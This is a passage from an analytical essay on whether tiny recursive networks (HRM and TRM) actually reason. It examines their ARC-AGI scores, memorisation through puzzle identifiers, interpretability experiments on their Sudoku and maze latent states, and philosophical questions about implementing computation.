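ARC Prize trained a TRM to verify its score and published the resulting network. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined that network in detail. When it ran once on each unaltered test input, it scored 29.25%. When it ran on 1,000 altered copies and submitted the most common answer, it scored 40.00%. (Both scores allow only one attempt, so they are lower than scores that allow two.)

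More than a quarter of the score therefore comes from running the network many times and voting. This is not recursion, because no run uses another's result. ARC Prize had reported that votes matter less than altered copies in training. HRM did nearly as well with 300 copies as with 1,000, and 30 copies brought it within 4% of its best result. The two findings may be compatible, since a few votes could provide most of the benefit and Roye-Azar and colleagues reduced the number of runs to one.

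TRM's answers also differ a lot between copies of the same task. When Gao and colleagues retrained TRM, its top answer was right for 40.0% of the tasks, but at least one of its 1,000 answers was right for 64.4%. TRM is therefore sensitive to changes that leave the rule equally hard, just as HRM was sensitive to the names of the digits in Sudoku.

### What counts as a step?

Roye-Azar and colleagues also decoded TRM's answer after each "recursion step". Accuracy was 38.25% after the first step and 40.50% after the fourth, a gain equivalent to nine tasks out of 400. It was still 40.50% after the sixth. They conclude that, at test time, this TRM behaves more like a network that answers in a single pass than like one that reasons in many steps.

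Whether that follows depends on what a "step" is. Roye-Azar and colleagues say their network was trained with four "latent cycles", whereas the best TRM in the original paper used six. That six counts the scratch-state updates in each cycle, and ARC Prize's settings for the network specify four such updates in each of three cycles per outer step. So a "step" is probably one of these updates. But Roye-Azar and colleagues also write that training supervises the answer across multiple recursion steps, and in TRM only outer steps receive that supervision.

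If a step is one of the smallest updates, "one step" could still involve a lot of looping. A TRM that updates its scratch state once per cycle, but keeps its three cycles and 16 outer steps, applies 192 layers, compared with 480 when it updates the scratch state four times per cycle. In that case, the result would show that TRM can work with shorter cycles, but not how well it would do in a single pass. If a step is an outer step, the conclusion is much better supported, and it agrees with what ARC Prize found for HRM.

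They also used all 1,000 copies and the vote at every depth. Voting can fix scattered mistakes that later steps would otherwise have fixed, so the loop might add more than 2.25 points to a single run without voting, but they did not measure this.

### What the puzzle identifier does

When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced every puzzle identifier with the same blank one, or with a random wrong one, TRM's accuracy fell from 40.00% to zero. The way TRM receives a task makes this result almost inevitable, so it does not prove that TRM had memorised the tasks.

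A person who attempts an ARC-AGI task sees the example pairs next to the test input. HRM and TRM never see them together. Training splits each task into separate input-output pairs, and at test time the network receives one input and one identifier. Here is a small input with the correct outputs for two different tasks:

```
input      task A      task B
 1 2        2 1         2 1
 1 0        0 1         2 0
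```

Task A mirrors the grid from left to right, while task B swaps colours 1 and 2. Nothing in the input shows which rule to apply, so the task identifier has to specify it. A random identifier is misleading because it belongs to another task. A person shown the test input with examples from a different task would also score about zero, however well they could reason.

The result does rule out the possibility that TRM recognised tasks from their colours or shapes, without using the identifier. Inputs within a task often look alike, but if TRM could reliably recognise tasks this way, it would have solved at least some of them with a blank identifier.

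The network trains on the example pairs from the evaluation tasks, under their own identifiers, as well as on the benchmark's official training tasks. Roye-Azar and colleagues say that the evaluation identifiers do not overlap with the training identifiers, but this can only be true of the identifiers for the official training tasks. Without training on the evaluation examples, the correct identifier would be as useless as a random one, so neither HRM nor TRM can attempt a new task until it has trained on that task's examples. Wang and colleagues told ARC Prize that they had tried showing the network the examples directly. This worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but identifiers worked much better on the small ARC dataset.

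The identifiers also take up most of the memory. Neri and colleagues count 6.8 million parameters in TRM's network and another 448.7 million in its table of identifiers. Published parameter counts leave out the table, which has about 876,000 rows of 512 numbers, one row for each altered copy of each task. About 98.5% of the trained parameters are therefore in the table, each specific to one altered copy of one task. A single run uses only one row, so the table does not make TRM a large network in the usual sense.

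### What is left of the memorisation charge

TRM can't have memorised the test answers, because neither they nor the test inputs were in its training data. It trained on two or three examples of each rule, in up to 1,000 altered forms, and applied what it had learned to a new input correctly about 40% of the time. This is generalisation, but only to new inputs for rules it had already seen examples of.

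ARC Prize makes the narrower claim that most of the performance comes from "memorizing solutions to the specific tasks" in the evaluation set. "Solutions" here must mean the tasks' rules, to the extent that training captured them. The evidence is in the last row of the earlier table, where HRM reached 31% after training only on examples from the 400 evaluation tasks. Adding the 400 official training tasks and 160 tasks from ConceptARC, a related collection, raised the score by only ten points. So HRM learns each rule mostly from that rule's own examples and gains comparatively little from practice on other tasks.

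Even the 31% may come partly from training on other tasks, because the 400 evaluation tasks share ideas. The cleanest test would be to train a separate HRM on each task. ARC Prize did not have time for this but guessed that the score would be close to 21%, which Liao and Gu had achieved by training on one task at a time with a different method. If that guess is right, HRM could get about half of its public score by training only on the examples of the task at hand.

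### A program in the weights

ARC Prize suggests thinking of training as a way to write programs. At first, a new task's identifier is a row of arbitrary numbers, and the network's output for the first example is wrong. Training adjusts the row and the shared weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times across all the examples and their altered copies. Eventually the network, given that row, turns each example input into roughly the right output. The row and the weights together then work like a program for the task, and the test run applies that program to a new input.

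Roye-Azar and colleagues similarly suggest that the identifier is a key that retrieves a program for one task, and that the small looped network is an interpreter shared by all tasks. They call this a "neural hash map", after the data structure that finds a stored item by its key. They present it as a hypothesis because they measured only the network's answers, not its internal workings. The training settings are compatible with it, since the identifiers' learning rate is 100 times the network's. But training changes both, so either could hold most of the program.

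A shared interpreter should let a model learn new tasks with less computation, and there is some evidence that it does. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes a TRM that was first trained on 1,280 public tasks for 48 hours on four GPUs. It could then be trained further on new competition tasks within the contest's computing limit, which training TRM from scratch far exceeded. This suggests that the weights had learned something general about such puzzles, since a store of unrelated answers would not have made new tasks easier to learn.

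ARC Prize also suspects that HRM's approach will not generalise, because its program remains implicit. Some other ARC-AGI systems write an explicit program that a person can read and check.

### Is the reasoning in the training or in the run?

A person who solves an ARC-AGI task first works out the rule from the examples and then applies it. Working out the rule is the harder part for most people, and it is what the benchmark is meant to test. HRM and TRM learn the rule during training. ARC Prize's run on the 100 hidden tasks took over nine hours because it included training on their examples. When the latent updates begin on a test input, all the information the network will have about the rule is already in its weights and identifier.

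Someone could reply that this division is unimportant, and that training and running together form one slow reasoner. Training meets the criteria set out earlier fairly well, since each adjustment depends on the ones before it, errors drive the corrections, and the same procedure works on new tasks. Block's remark that a machine's intelligence is its own if its designers gave it general ways to learn would also support this view.

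But training resembles Newton's method, since its intermediate states are only rough versions of the final program and contain no evident reasons for it. Image classifiers learn the same way, so if this is reasoning, every trained neural network has reasoned. Anyone who makes this reply also gives up Wang and Jolicoeur-Martineau's claim that the reasoning takes place in the latent state during a run.

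Applying a rule can take reasoning too. A rule such as "colour every region that a wall encloses" may require many dependent steps, as filling in the dead ends of a maze does. Perhaps the later outer steps matter a lot for a few such tasks, and this doesn't show in the averages. None of the ARC-AGI experiments described here sorts the tasks by how many steps their rules require.

For that reason, ARC-AGI is weaker evidence about latent updates than its prominence suggests, for either side. Sudoku puzzles all have the same rules and each test puzzle is new, so the network can learn how to solve Sudokus in training but has to work out each test puzzle entirely during the run. Longer runs bring large gains on Sudoku but not on ARC-AGI.

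## Do the intermediate states contain steps of an argument?

If a network solves a Sudoku by reasoning, its latent state should contain both a draft of the answer and reasons for it, such as the fact that a certain cell can't be a 4. Researchers can look for these by training a classifier to predict some fact from the state, or by altering the state during a run and watching the answer. Rodrigues and Kang did both to HRM, mostly using the trained networks that Wang and colleagues had released. They found a draft solution that clearly controls the answer. They could also predict from the state which cells broke a rule, but deleting the directions in the state that they had used for this did no more damage than deleting random ones.

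### Sudoku with one looped state

Rodrigues and Kang first trained four other networks of about HRM's size on the same Sudokus. Two loop a single latent state 16 times, and the other two process the grid once. The looped networks solved 51.4% and 48.4% of 500 test puzzles, while the other two solved at most 0.4%. HRM did slightly worse than the better looped network, so having a fast and a slow state doesn't explain its Sudoku score.

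The match between one state and two is only approximate. The better looped network's 51.4% is the best score among several saved versions, chosen on the same 500 puzzles, and it fell to 25.4% after two more epochs of training. TRM also did worse with one state until Glass and colleagues redesigned it. So only some flat networks can match HRM. Two states also have the advantage that an experimenter can alter them separately.

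### Deleting, freezing and replacing a state

Rodrigues and Kang altered HRM's states. They deleted a state by setting all its numbers to zero, or froze it so that it kept its value while the other state went on changing. They also transplanted states between steps of the same run or from a run on a different puzzle. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to or took from the score, which is the share of cells filled correctly (including the clues) for Sudoku and the share of answers with a valid path for mazes.

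| Change | Sudoku, slow state | Sudoku, fast state | Maze, slow state | Maze, fast state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted at every outer step | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Deleted at the last outer step only | −26.0 | −1.0 at most | −38.5 | −4.5 at most |
| Frozen from the fifth outer step | −2.0 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Replaced at the fifth outer step by another puzzle's state | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |

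The clearest result comes from replacing HRM's slow state on one Sudoku with its slow state from another. HRM normally filled 78.3% of the cells correctly, but only 11.6% when the replacement was made at the last outer step. Two unrelated completed Sudokus agree in about one cell in nine, or 11%, so HRM's output must have been close to a solution of the other puzzle. It even overwrote some of the clues in its input. The slow state therefore holds a draft solution to a particular puzzle, and HRM's answer follows that draft.

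The same experiment is evidence that HRM corrects errors poorly. After the replacement at the fifth outer step, HRM ran for at least eleven more outer steps and received the correct clues at every fast update, yet it ended with only 17.7% of the cells right. By contrast, the maze network built by Bansal and colleagues went back to solving the maze in its input after a similar replacement. HRM can rebuild a missing draft, since deleting its slow state at the first outer step lowered accuracy by only 6.8 points, but it rarely discards a complete draft that contradicts the clues.

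The draft also improves over the run, at least on average. Freezing the slow state near the start lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, while freezing it from the fifth step lowered it by 2.0. Rodrigues and Kang also moved slow states between steps of the same run. Putting a late state into the third outer step raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points, and putting the state from the eleventh step into later ones lowered it by 0.2 to 0.6. They conclude that refinement is monotonic, meaning each state is better than the one before. But moving states changed accuracy by less than one cell per puzzle, and an average can rise steadily while individual puzzles stall and then jump, as Ren and Liu observed.

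Deletion is harder to interpret than replacement. Deleting the slow state at every outer step did less damage than deleting it only at the last one. If deletion only removed information, it should have done at least as much. Part of the damage probably comes from pairing an empty slow state with a fast state from late in the run, a combination that never occurs in a normal run. A large effect from deletion can therefore exaggerate how much the network depended on the deleted content.

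Deleting the fast state once, freezing it or replacing it had almost no effect on HRM's Sudoku accuracy, but deleting it at every step reduced accuracy to 62.5% of cells, about the level of the one-pass Transformer. HRM seems to need ordinary values in its fast state, but it doesn't seem to need those values to keep changing. This is some evidence against Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison between the fast state and a chain of thought, because freezing the fast state should do some harm if it recorded how the network had reached its current draft and later updates relied on that record.

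### The path in a maze

In mazes, the roles are nearly reversed. Replacing the fast state with one from another maze lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points at every step tested from the fifth onward. Replacing the slow state had little effect until the last step, where it lowered the share by 26 points. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the fast state carries the path during the run and that the slow state matters mainly when the output layer reads the answer from it.

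Deletion alone would have suggested the opposite, since deleting the fast state at any one step cut accuracy by at most 4.5 points. The two results are compatible if HRM can quickly rebuild a deleted fast state from the slow state and the maze, whereas a fast state from another maze supplies a competing path. Deletion tests whether the network needs a state, while replacement tests whether the answer follows the state's contents.

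HRM also finds most paths within two outer steps. Its first answer contains a valid path in 24.7% of mazes and its second in 88.7%, after which the share levels off near 93%. These paths are over 110 cells long and two outer steps apply only 48 layers, so any argument for the path in the early updates must cover many cells at a time. Later outer steps add few valid paths, which also explains why freezing either state was harmless.

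Each of these results comes from one trained network per task, so the difference between Sudoku and mazes could come from the tasks or from chance differences in training.

### Do fast and slow states have fixed roles?

Other networks divide the work differently. Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (*One Model, Two Roles*, 2026) combined TRM's single shared network with HRM's one-step gradient and trained it five times on each task. When they decoded both states after every update, the slow state always gave a complete grid. The fast state left some cells blank, and the blanks moved from one update to the next.

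Shen and colleagues warn against interpreting the blanks as cells that the network is still considering, because training fits the output layer only to the slow state. A blank read from the fast state may just be what that layer produces when given numbers it was never trained on.

Freezing either state reduced the share of solved puzzles from 55.1% to zero on Sudoku and from 71.0% to zero on mazes. The fast state is therefore necessary in this network, although freezing the fast state in HRM had no effect. On Sudoku, freezing this network's fast state made the slow state change much more in one training run and less in two others.

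Shen and colleagues also tested what the division of labour depends on. As in TRM, the puzzle normally enters only the fast updates. When they supplied it at both kinds of update, the visible difference between the states disappeared and Sudoku accuracy fell from 60.0% to 52.1%. Adding a temporary marker that identified the state under revision brought accuracy back to 58.2%. The shared network evidently benefits from treating the two states differently, but the design does not specify what either should contain.

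Their most suggestive finding concerns attention. Fast updates gave more attention than slow ones to cells in the same row, column or block, about 47% more in the deepest layer. In the deeper layers they also gave extra weight to cells whose current digits broke a rule, as a solver that notices and repairs conflicts should. But this extra weight was less than half a percentage point of total attention per cell, and no such effect appeared in mazes. Shen and colleagues did show by intervention that access to neighbouring cells helps the network solve puzzles, but this doesn't show that the network reacts to broken rules.

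### Reading a broken rule

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from the latent state. The usual linear probe takes a cell's 512 numbers z, multiplies each by a learned weight, and answers yes if the sum is above a threshold. The weights form a direction w, and the sum is written z·w. Rodrigues and Kang trained probes on about 32,000 cells and tested them on 8,100 others. After the last outer step, probes on the slow state told whether a cell's digit was repeated in its row, column or block with 88.3%, 87.8% and 87.5% accuracy, respectively. At the first outer step, accuracy was about 74%. Probes on the fast state did almost as well.

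These figures are less impressive than they look, because a probe can score well by always giving the more common answer. Another set of probes predicted whether a cell's current digit was correct, and reached 82.5% on the slow state. But HRM fills about 82% of cells correctly by the end, so always answering "correct" would do about as well. Similarly, probes detected valid maze paths with 95.7% accuracy when about 93% of the paths were valid. Rodrigues and Kang list no such baseline for broken rules. Most cells presumably break no rules by the last step, so part of the 88% must come from answering "no" for cells where that is the usual answer.

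The row, column and block probes learned almost the same direction. Their average similarity was 0.95, where identical directions score 1 and random ones about 0.04. This suggests that the probes do detect a general sign of a problem in a cell, such as a low chance that its digit is right, but hardly distinguish which rule is broken. An argument for changing a digit would need more specific information, such as that the row already has a 7.

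### Deleting what the probe reads

HRM might never use the information that a probe finds. To test this, Rodrigues and Kang deleted each probe's direction from the state:

z ← z − (z·w)w

Here w is scaled to length 1. Suppose the state had only two numbers, z = (2, 1), and the probe's direction was w = (0.6, 0.8). Then z·w = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and the deletion gives

(2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

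The probe's total for the new state is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The operation gives every state a total of 0, so the total no longer distinguishes them. The part of each state at right angles to w doesn't change.

If HRM used this direction to correct broken rules, deleting it should have hurt performance more than deleting a random direction of the same length. On both Sudoku and mazes, the two deletions did about the same harm, which was close to none. The probe's success shows that the information is available in the state, but this test gives no reason to think that HRM uses it along the probe's direction.

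HRM may still use information about broken rules. Suppose a network marks a conflict by setting two numbers to (1, 1), and no conflict by setting them to (0, 0). A probe could detect the conflict from the first number alone. Deleting that number leaves (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the second number still distinguishes the two cases. A state of 512 numbers per cell could hold many such duplicates. Later updates may also restore what the experimenter deleted, as they seem to do when they rebuild an empty fast state.

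Rodrigues and Kang acknowledge that HRM's computation may be spread across the state, but they still summarise it as "constraint-aware iterative refinement". Altering the slow states provided good causal evidence for the refinement, but "constraint-aware" rests largely on the probe findings, which failed the causal test.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can find features that the experimenter didn't think to look for, which a probe cannot. It is a second network trained to turn each state into a much longer list of numbers and then reconstruct the state from that list. A penalty keeps most of the numbers at zero, in the hope that each entry, or feature, will represent one recognisable thing. An experimenter can set chosen features to zero, reconstruct the state and let the run continue.

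Rodrigues and Kang trained such autoencoders on HRM, with 2,048 features in the main version. They compared removing the 50 most strongly active features with removing 50 random ones.

| Task or training method | Top 50 features | Random 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Maze | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | +1.27 | +1.28 |
| Sudoku, retrained with the one-step gradient | −1.59 | −1.37 |
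| Sudoku, retrained with full backpropagation within each outer step | −29.64 | −29.63 |

The measures are correct cells for Sudoku, valid paths for mazes and correctly coloured cells for ARC-AGI-2. None of the differences between the columns is statistically significant. The last two rows show results from a test of whether HRM's training shortcut had prevented compact features from forming. A network trained with the gradient passing through all six updates of an outer step was far more sensitive to the procedure, but which features were removed made no difference.

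Rodrigues and Kang infer that the causally important part of the state is distributed instead of concentrated in a few features. That may be true, but the equal harm has a simpler explanation. They measured the harm against an unaltered run. An autoencoder never reconstructs a state perfectly, so sending the state through it would do some damage even if no features were removed, and that damage would be the same in both columns.

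Several of the paper's own figures suggest this. Of the 2,048 features, 1,799 never fire or fire less than 0.1% of the time, so a random set of 50 from the whole list would contain only about six that fire more often. Removing those six would then have done as much harm as removing the 50 most active. Removing 32 features lowered the Sudoku score by about 12 points, but removing 50 lowered it by less than 4. Two losses of nearly 30 points also differ by only 0.01, which is hard to explain if they came from the particular features removed. A run with the reconstructed state and no deletions would show how much of the harm comes from removing features.

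One result hints that importance is concentrated in a few features. Removing only the 16 most active features lowered the score by 3.08 points, compared with 2.13 for 16 random ones, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. The most active features also needn't be the most important. A feature that is strongly active in every cell may encode something routine, and one that determines the answer may be active only weakly and rarely.

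Rodrigues and Kang also checked whether any feature matched a known Sudoku fact. One was whether only one digit could still go in a cell, which is the premise of the simplest Sudoku inference. No feature stood out for any of the facts they tested. The highest correlation was 0.41, with a repeated digit in a block, and the same feature correlated almost as strongly with something else. This is better evidence against neatly separated inferences than the deletion results, since it doesn't depend on how well the altered network runs, but it applies only to this autoencoder's features.

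### How far a disturbance spreads

If a network follows Sudoku's rules, a change to one cell should affect the cells in its row, column or block before it affects the rest. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, tested something close to this in HRM and TRM. They added random noise to the state of a single cell and measured how the resulting change was distributed over the grid. Their locality score is the share of the change that stays in the disturbed cell's neighbourhood. The neighbourhood is the cell and the ones next to it on the path in a maze, the cell's 3×3 block in Sudoku, and the coloured object that contains the cell in ARC-AGI.

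Miyanishi and Morimura found that disturbances within the slow state stayed at least as local as those within the fast state, in both networks and all three kinds of puzzle. The difference was largest in TRM on mazes, where 58.0% of the change stayed in the neighbourhood for the slow state and 3.2% for the fast one, compared with 2.6% for an even spread. Wang and colleagues describe the slow module as an abstract planner, which suggests that disturbances there should instead spread widely. Over repeated cycles, the slow state could pass these local changes further across the grid.

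This seems to conflict with Shen and colleagues' finding that fast updates are local, but the two groups studied different networks and measured different things. Shen and colleagues measured which cells an update draws on, while Miyanishi and Morimura measured where a disturbance goes. Even within HRM, the answer depends on the method. When Miyanishi and Morimura calculated the effect of infinitely small changes on mazes and Sudokus, the fast state was more local. "Local" and "global" therefore describe the results of particular measurements and are unreliable names for what a module does.

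For Sudoku, they also tested whether disturbances spread more strongly between cells that share a row, column or block. About a quarter of all pairs of cells are related in this way, so if the rules guided the spread, related cells should receive much more than a quarter of the effect. Instead, noise in one cell affected related and unrelated cells roughly in proportion to their numbers, and removing autoencoder features gave the same pattern. Only the calculation with infinitely small changes showed a clear preference for related cells, particularly for cells in the same column in HRM's fast state.

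The sceptic can reasonably count this against rule-following, but random noise is a poor substitute for a new fact. Noise doesn't encode that a cell now contains a 4, so no particular conclusion should follow from it. A person briefly dazzled while looking at one cell might also make mistakes all over the grid. The experiment shows how disruption spreads, and a network could respond differently to meaningful changes.

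### What a located inference looks like

Researchers have used the same methods to find definite inferences in another Sudoku network. For *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an ordinary eight-layer Transformer to write solutions one digit at a time. It solves 97.5% of its test puzzles, which are not from Sudoku-Extreme. Probes of the middle layers identified with perfect accuracy which digits were already in each row, column and block. When Kniazev and Fijalkow altered the state to indicate that a digit was already in a cell's row, column and block, the network's first choice changed in about 99% of cases. At the two most effective layers, roughly three quarters of the new choices were legal moves.

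The last layer also contains 91 units that each respond when one particular cell has only one possible digit left. Disabling the unit for a cell lowered the probability of the correct move there by 0.59 on average, but hardly affected another cell that also had only one possible digit left. This is a step of an argument in a fairly strong sense, because the unit responds to a premise, that only one digit fits, and causes the network to act on it.

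These results show that the failure to find such steps in HRM isn't simply because probes don't work on Sudoku. But the comparison is uneven, because Kniazev and Fijalkow trained their network on 2.7 million records of a conventional solver at work. That solver filled cells with one remaining digit before trying anything else, so the training data contained the inference they later found in the network. HRM was trained only on puzzles and solutions, which didn't require it to divide the work into the same steps. Kniazev and Fijalkow also replaced three directions with meaningful values, which is a stronger intervention than deleting one.

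Looped networks can contain readable procedures too. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) traces a repeating computation in a looped Transformer and derives an interpretable approximation of its circuit, though only for specific types of problem. The results for Huginn, a larger looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, are closer to those for HRM. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found limited evidence of readable intermediate steps in Huginn, and what could be read depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method.

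### Drafts and reasons

Defenders of latent reasoning can point out that the whole state holds a solution to the puzzle, that this solution improves on average, and that altering the state changes the answer. If reasoning is the parallel adjustment that Harman describes, experimenters shouldn't expect to find a separate unit for each inference. People accept that a person has reasoned without requiring that the person's brain have one cell for "this row already has a 7".

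Behaviour also provides some evidence that a small network can work through deductions in order. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) grades Sudokus by how many rounds of simple deduction a conventional solver needs. In a network with 1.1 million parameters, which updates its state until it settles, the number of updates needed to solve a puzzle had a correlation of 0.85 with the number of rounds. This would be expected if the network could make each deduction only after the one before it. But the same pattern would appear if puzzles needing more rounds were harder for some other reason, and a smaller recursive version of the network solved 80% of the puzzles at its first stage.

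A sceptic would reply that every clear causal result for HRM concerns a draft answer, which Newton's method also keeps. HRM would differ from Newton's method if it had a state that held reasons for the draft. Attempts to find such a state have found only a general signal that something is wrong, and HRM may not use that signal. The attempts could have failed because the reasons are coded in a distributed way or because there are none, so anyone who appeals to distributed coding still has to show that the reasons exist.

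On present evidence, HRM only partly meets the requirement of causal content, about as well as Newton's method does. The sceptic is right that nobody has found an inference in its latent state, but the searches have been too narrow to rule one out. Researchers deleted single directions or features ranked by size. Neither method tests whether changing one fact about a Sudoku, such as which digits a cell can still contain, changes the answer as the rules require.

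## Why does iterated computation look more intelligible than it is?

HRM can easily look as if it is making inferences, although nobody has found an inference in its latent state. Decoding the state after every update gives a series of Sudoku grids in which digits appear, conflict and change, much as they do when a person solves a puzzle in pencil. Wang and colleagues published such a series in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* and interpreted it as search and backtracking.

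### Watching the grids change

HRM revises its slow state only once per cycle, so Wang and colleagues needed an extra calculation to get a grid at every small update. They ran the slow module one more time on the current pair of states and decoded the result:

z̄ = f_H(z_H, z_L)

ȳ = f_O(z̄)

Here f_O is the output layer and ȳ is the grid in the picture. The series therefore includes grids that HRM doesn't compute in an ordinary run.

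In the maze, HRM seemed to explore several paths at once, drop the blocked or inefficient ones, and then refine an outline. In the Sudoku, its strategy "resembles a depth-first search approach", backtracking at dead ends. In the ARC-AGI task, it seemed to make small improvements until it reached the solution. Wang and colleagues say a definitive account of HRM's algorithm is beyond the paper's scope, but that HRM is "likely choosing an effective strategy" for each task.

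The pictures show which cells changed and, for the Sudoku, which cells broke a rule. A backtracking program uses depth-first search, which involves more than changing digits. When the program gives up on a digit, it also erases everything it wrote after that digit, and it doesn't try the same digit there again until something earlier has changed. Both patterns would be easy to look for in a series of grids, but Wang and colleagues don't report looking for them. A solver that backtracked at contradictions should also have abandoned the drafts that Rodrigues and Kang transplanted from other puzzles, but HRM mostly kept them.

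Decoding can also make a small change look like a decision. Suppose the probabilities for one cell go through these values:

| Update | Probability of 4 | Probability of 7 | Decoded digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 4 |

The digit in the grid changed from 4 to 7 and back when each probability moved by only two points, which need not have involved a contradiction. Someone watching the grid would think the solver had tried a 7, run into trouble and gone back to the 4. Krishna and colleagues found a milder version of this in TRM, whose decoded digits often changed before it reached a solution while its latent state changed comparatively little.

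On Jolicoeur-Martineau's simpler account, the slow state is just the current draft of the answer. Deep supervision would then produce a series of increasingly plausible grids regardless of what the network computed between them. The grids are still a good source of hypotheses. For example, if HRM explores several paths through a maze at once, blocking one of them during the run should make it settle on another.

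### The comparison with a mouse's brain

Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the mouse cortex. They measured how many directions each latent state makes substantial use of, with a quantity called the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λᵢ is how much the state varies along one direction. PR is 1 if all the variation is along one direction, and 4²/4 = 4 if it is split equally among four. In the mouse cortex, areas that process more abstract information tend to have a higher PR than sensory areas.

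The researchers recorded HRM's states while it worked on 100 Sudokus, and repeated the measurement on an HRM with random weights.

| Network | PR of slow state | PR of fast state | Slow divided by fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained HRM | 89.95 | 30.22 | 2.98 |
| Untrained HRM | 40.75 | 42.09 | 0.97 |

They put the corresponding ratio in the mouse cortex at about 2.25 and call this a close match. They suggest that HRM "has discovered a fundamental organizational principle" behind flexible reasoning, but stress that the evidence is correlational.

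The untrained network is a good control. It shows that the difference between the two states comes from training, but not that it has anything to do with reasoning. If the slow state holds the draft answer, it has to differ for each of 100 puzzles with different solutions, and that alone could spread its variation over many directions. This would also explain why the slow state's PR rose as Wang and colleagues went from 10 puzzles to 100. The fast state's PR stayed about the same, so the ratio of 2.98 depends on the number of puzzles, and its closeness to the mouse's 2.25 means little.

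Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that the biological arguments for HRM make it hard to tell which of its parts help and why. TRM doesn't rely on those arguments and works better than HRM. Splitting TRM's scratch state into six parts lowered accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 87.4% to 77.6%, so its two states don't seem to be the start of a longer hierarchy.

### Flat pictures of a large space

When HRM works on a Sudoku, each of its two states consists of 41,472 numbers. Wang and colleagues, like Ren and Liu, plotted the path of a state along only the two directions in which it varied most.

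The participation ratio limits how much a plot like this can show. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of the total variation along the two plotted directions. The squares of all the shares add up to 1/PR, so

(p₁ + p₂)² ≤ 2(p₁² + p₂²) ≤ 2/PR

With a PR of 89.95, p₁ + p₂ can't exceed 0.149, so any two-dimensional projection of the slow states from those 100 Sudokus leaves out at least 85% of their variation. Two states that overlap in the plot may be far apart in the full space.

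A single run usually varies in fewer directions, so a plot of one run can keep more of the variation. But it can look orderly even if the process isn't. Imagine a point that takes a long series of random steps in a space with thousands of dimensions. Plotted along its two main directions, the path is close to a smooth arc. Up to scale, its coordinates are

x = cos θ, y = cos 2θ = 2x² − 1

as θ runs from 0 to π. These two directions contain about 76% of the variation. The point seems to set out in one direction, turn once and head for a destination, although every step was random.

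Ren and Liu's experiments, which restarted HRM from many different states, are therefore much better evidence that a run can get stuck than the shape of the run's path is.

### Hopeful names

Names can mislead in the same way as pictures. In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised "wishful mnemonics", names for parts of a program that describe what the programmer hopes they do. A programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understands. One of his examples was the General Problem Solver, an early puzzle-solving program whose name had caused a lot of needless excitement.

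Some papers still describe repeated computation as reasoning or thinking. In the published pseudocode for TRM, a comment labels the loop that updates the scratch state "latent reasoning". *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) calls the repeated application of one Transformer block "vertical Chain-of-Thought" and says that the model "thinks deeper".

McDermott's remedy can easily be tried on HRM by calling the fast module A and the slow module B. B still updates less often than A, and replacing B's state with the state from another Sudoku still changes the answer. But the claim that B does "abstract planning" now needs separate evidence, and there is very little. The remedy also applies to the sceptics' word "guessing". Without it, Ren and Liu's result is only a plateau in the error followed by a sudden drop.

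### Can a rock solve a Sudoku?

Better names and pictures would still leave a harder problem, which is what makes it true that a physical process carries out one computation and not another. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of machine with a list of states and rules for moving between them. Take a rock that cools slowly after sunset, and label its states like this:

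| Time | Temperature | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 21.4 °C | Suppose the cell contains a 4 |
| 9:01 | 21.3 °C | Find two 7s in the row |
| 9:02 | 21.1 °C | Rule out the 4 |
| 9:03 | 21.0 °C | Write a 9 instead |

Suppose we label each temperature a rock passes through with a state of a Sudoku solver, in the order the solver would reach them. Two temperatures can share a label if the solver returns to an earlier state. Since each state of the rock leads to the next, the rock solves the Sudoku under this mapping, and it would play chess under a different one.

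The obvious reply is that the rock would have cooled the same way if the puzzle had been different. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that, on this view, a mapping must also hold for runs that could have happened but didn't. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) replies to Putnam similarly, arguing that a wall or a rock has no independent outputs for distinct inputs, and that relabelling its states afterwards doesn't create them.

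This reply isn't enough, because Putnam's construction puts no limits on how states are defined. A single "state" of the rock can be a long list of unrelated physical conditions joined by "or", and with enough conditions, someone can match even the runs that didn't happen. In 1996 the philosopher David Chalmers therefore added the requirement that when a computation's state has parts, each must correspond to its own part of the physical system. An ordinary rock doesn't come close to meeting this requirement for the Sudoku solver, because each of the 81 cells would need its own piece of rock, and changing one piece would have to affect the others in the way the program requires.

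### Any algorithm in any network

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use a similar standard called causal abstraction. By this standard, a network implements an algorithm if changing a part of the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this standard is also trivial if there are no limits on how the network is mapped to the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes the result as an even stronger version of the old triviality arguments.

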